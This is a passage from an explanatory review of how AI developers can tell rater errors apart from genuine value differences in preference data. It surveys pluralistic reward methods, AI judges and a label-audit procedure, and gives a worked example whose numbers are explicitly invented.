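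Other methods keep fewer models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a small set of reward functions, chosen so that the share of functions that score an answer higher roughly matches the share of people who prefer it. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a proof of concept, describes each rater as a weighted mixture of a few basic reward functions and then selects a jury from the resulting models.

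These methods preserve votes that result from Ruth's haste as well as those that reflect Ines's values. With ten reward functions and a 60/40 vote, four functions would favour the long answer even if everyone who voted for it had missed the dose. A developer using jury learning could reserve seats for people who usually notice planted errors, but careful readers may have different values from everyone else. Requiring careful readers within each group would be safer, because the jury would still include people who care less about accuracy.

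*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models of individual raters were more accurate for raters who agreed with others, and that having more of a rater's own labels brought no significant benefit. These methods therefore do worst at representing the people they are meant to protect, those who often disagree with others. But raters who often miss evidence also disagree more, so a poor prediction doesn't show that a rater has an unusual outlook.

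There is still a practical case for keeping split votes by default. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compared five ways of handling them in training. Keeping every rating reduced the trained model's toxicity by 0.242, majority voting by 0.158, and using only unanimous items by 0.039. The last reduction may be smaller partly because discarding every disagreement leaves fewer training examples. The experiment measured toxicity, not factual errors, so it provides little evidence about how to handle false doses. Even a dissenting vote on toxicity can be a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) argues against majority labels for hate speech but acknowledges that a two-to-one split could come from one rater misreading the post.

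### AI judges on contested items

Developers increasingly replace raters with AI judges, which can read every paragraph of every answer. This should reduce missed evidence, but it creates a problem when people's values differ. When Zhang and colleagues asked an AI judge to compare answers from MultiPref, it picked a winner about as often in contested pairs (74%) as in pairs where people agreed (73%). Of the 50 prompts in another benchmark that their reward model rated most divisive, 21 involved a dispute over whether to comply with a request or refuse, and the judge sided with complying every time.

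A developer could instead ask the AI to estimate what share of people would choose a given label. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using labels for hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They compared reasoning models, which are trained on problems with checkable answers such as maths and code, with models trained on human preferences. On strongly contested items, the reasoning models came closer to the true share in only 18% of matched comparisons. Asking the preference-trained models to think step by step improved their estimates in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself was not the problem.

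Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that those from the reasoning models were usually based on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, whereas those from the preference-trained models took people's different backgrounds into account. Training the reasoning models on problems with one right answer could explain this assumption.

Neither group of models did well. On contested HelpSteer2 pairs, the reasoning models' estimates were off by an average of 24 percentage points, and the preference-trained models' estimates by 20 when they thought step by step. At least a third of raters were in the minority on every pair, so always answering 50% would never be off by more than 17 points. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody told the models that the pairs were contested. The reasoning models were also DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived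 from it, all from early 2025, so current ones may do better. A developer should check whether they do before using an AI judge in place of people who disagree.

AI judges may be more useful for finding disputed items than for settling them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 13 models' average agreement with a human rater fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones, and that the models disagreed more with one another on texts that divided people. This suggests looking for pairs where people split but the AI judges all agree and give the same specific reason. For example, if every judge cites the dose, some of the human raters may well have missed it.

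### A procedure for disputed items

The closest published rule for choosing between these responses comes from Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* It needs two additions to ordinary votes: some raters judge the same pair twice, and some can decline to choose. If many decline, the developer should ask more questions. If few decline but raters differ stably from one another, it should personalise the system. Otherwise, it should treat the disagreement as noise. They measure stable differences as

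τ = 2 × (how often two raters disagree − how often one rater disagrees with herself)

If the same 40% of raters always miss the false dose, two random raters disagree 48% of the time and no rater disagrees with herself, so τ is 0.96. It is also 0.96 if those raters always see the dose and forgive it. The rule therefore leads to personalising in both cases. In the first case, some users would get a chatbot that tolerates false doses because the raters who resemble them don't scroll down. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that stable disagreement need not reflect values.

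The rule also needs a lot of data. If both measures for a pair are at least 0.13 from the cut-offs, the formula guarantees the right choice 95% of the time with about 36,000 ordinary votes and 9,000 repeated ones. Far fewer were enough in the simulations, which still used 512 ordinary votes per pair. HelpSteer2 has three to five, and some preference datasets have only one.

A developer that wants to separate missed evidence from values has to add information about what raters saw. The methods covered so far fit together as follows:

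1. Split the question. Ask whether each answer contains a harmful factual error separately from which answer is better overall.
2. Draw a random sample of disputed pairs, and a smaller one of pairs on which raters agreed, since they may all have missed the same thing.
3. Check exposure. Have an expert, perhaps with an AI critic, mark passages in both answers that might change a vote, and look up which raters reached them.
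4. Cue and re-ask. Show the original raters the passage and any sourced correction, without a verdict, and let them vote again. Show some of them a trivial correction first, to measure how many change their minds just because somebody asked.
5. Act on the result. If raters now agree, correct the label. If they remain split and understand the question in the same way, keep the distribution of votes. If they understood the question differently, rewrite the criterion and collect new votes. If none of these fits, leave the pair undecided.

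The developer should keep every individual vote, including the ones it corrects. Xu, Santosh and Plank recommend publishing each rater's votes, because they can't be recovered from an average. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) advises recording who disagrees with whom, on which items and how confidently, before deciding how a system should handle the disagreement.

### An example with invented numbers

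Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of answers to health questions, with three votes on each pair. Raters agree on 7,000 pairs and split two to one on 3,000. The software recorded which paragraphs each rater reached. The developer samples 300 of the split pairs.

An expert finds a potentially decisive passage in 180 of the pairs. The raters see the passage and vote again, and on 90 pairs they now agree. On 70 of these, none of the raters who switched had reached the passage before, so the developer corrects the label. On the other 20, at least one rater who switched had reached it the first time. She may have overlooked the passage, or she may have taken the correction as a hint, so the developer leaves these pairs undecided.

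The developer randomly chose 60 of the 180 pairs to get a trivial correction first, and raters came to agree on six of them before seeing the real evidence. At that rate, about 18 of the 180 pairs would have ended in agreement without the real evidence. Twenty is therefore about the right number of pairs to set aside, although those 20 may not include all the pairs that would have ended in agreement anyway.

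Of the 90 pairs that remain split, there are 60 on which raters understand the question the same way, 20 on which they understand it differently, and 10 on which they change their votes for no clear reason. For the 120 pairs without a decisive passage, the developer asks the raters to vote again and say what they took "better" to mean. They keep their votes and understand the question the same way on 70 pairs, understand it differently on 25, and reverse their votes without new information on 25.

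| Result | Sampled pairs | Estimate for all 3,000 | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree once they see the passage | 70 | 700 | Corrects the label |
| Raters stay split on the same question | 130 | 1,300 | Trains on the share of votes for each answer |
| Raters understood the question differently | 45 | 450 | Rewrites the criterion and collects new votes |
| The cause is unclear | 55 | 550 | Leaves the pair out of training |

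One pair of answers can need both a correction and a distribution of votes. Suppose Ruth and Ines preferred the long answer to the fever question, and Omar preferred the short one. Ruth switches when she sees the dose, but Ines doesn't, so the vote is now two to one for the short answer. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes would move from a score gap of 0.69 in favour of the long answer to 0.69 in favour of the short one. If the developer has ruled that an answer with a dangerous error always loses, the factual question decides the pair instead of the votes.

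The developer also samples 100 of the 7,000 pairs on which raters agreed, since examining only disputes would miss any wrong labels there. The expert finds a decisive passage in eight, and the raters reverse their verdict on five of those. That suggests about 350 of the 7,000 labels are wrong, though with such a small sample the true number could be anywhere from about 100 to 800.

The audit takes 1,104 new votes: 540 after the real evidence, 180 after trivial corrections, 360 on pairs without a decisive passage, and 24 on agreed pairs. It also takes 400 expert checks. If a check costs as much as five ratings, the audit costs as much as about 3,100 ratings, or 10% of the original budget.

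So far the developer knows what to do with only the 300 sampled pairs. Checking the other 2,700 the same way would take far more ratings, so the developer looks for a pattern in the pairs it corrected. Suppose 60 of the 70 corrected pairs included an answer of more than 300 words, although only 100 of the 300 sampled pairs did. The developer can then check the remaining 900 or so long pairs, using up to 7,200 ratings, and expect to correct about 540 of them. It trains on the existing votes for the 1,800 short pairs and accepts that about 90 of them probably still contain missed evidence.

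The 55 undecided pairs are 18% of the sample, which is a lot to leave out. Some of them probably involve raters with no settled view, and asking the same people again won't resolve those. For the 20 pairs where a rater had already reached the passage before switching, the developer could ask new raters who see the evidence before first voting. This would show what informed people prefer, though not why the original raters disagreed.

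### Which steps have evidence behind them

| Step | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Splitting the question | Coyne cites research in which rating each aspect separately worked better than one overall rating |
| Re-examining a sample | Studies of legal documents and web pages found many clear mistakes |
| Checking exposure | Mouse records show what raters read, but no study above linked them to marked decisive passages |
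| Cueing and re-asking | Quotations helped fact-checkers in one experiment, but no study above tried this on preference votes with a trivial correction as a control |
| Keeping the distribution | Distributional reward models identify contested pairs better than standard ones do |
| Rewriting the criterion | Guidelines reduced disagreement in a small experiment with different raters before and after |
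| Choosing a response for each pair | Saravanan and colleagues tested their rule only on simulated votes |

The procedure as a whole is only a proposal. A developer could test it cheaply by questioning raters right after their first vote on pairs with planted errors, and counting how often the procedure corrects a vote like Ines's or preserves one like Ruth's.
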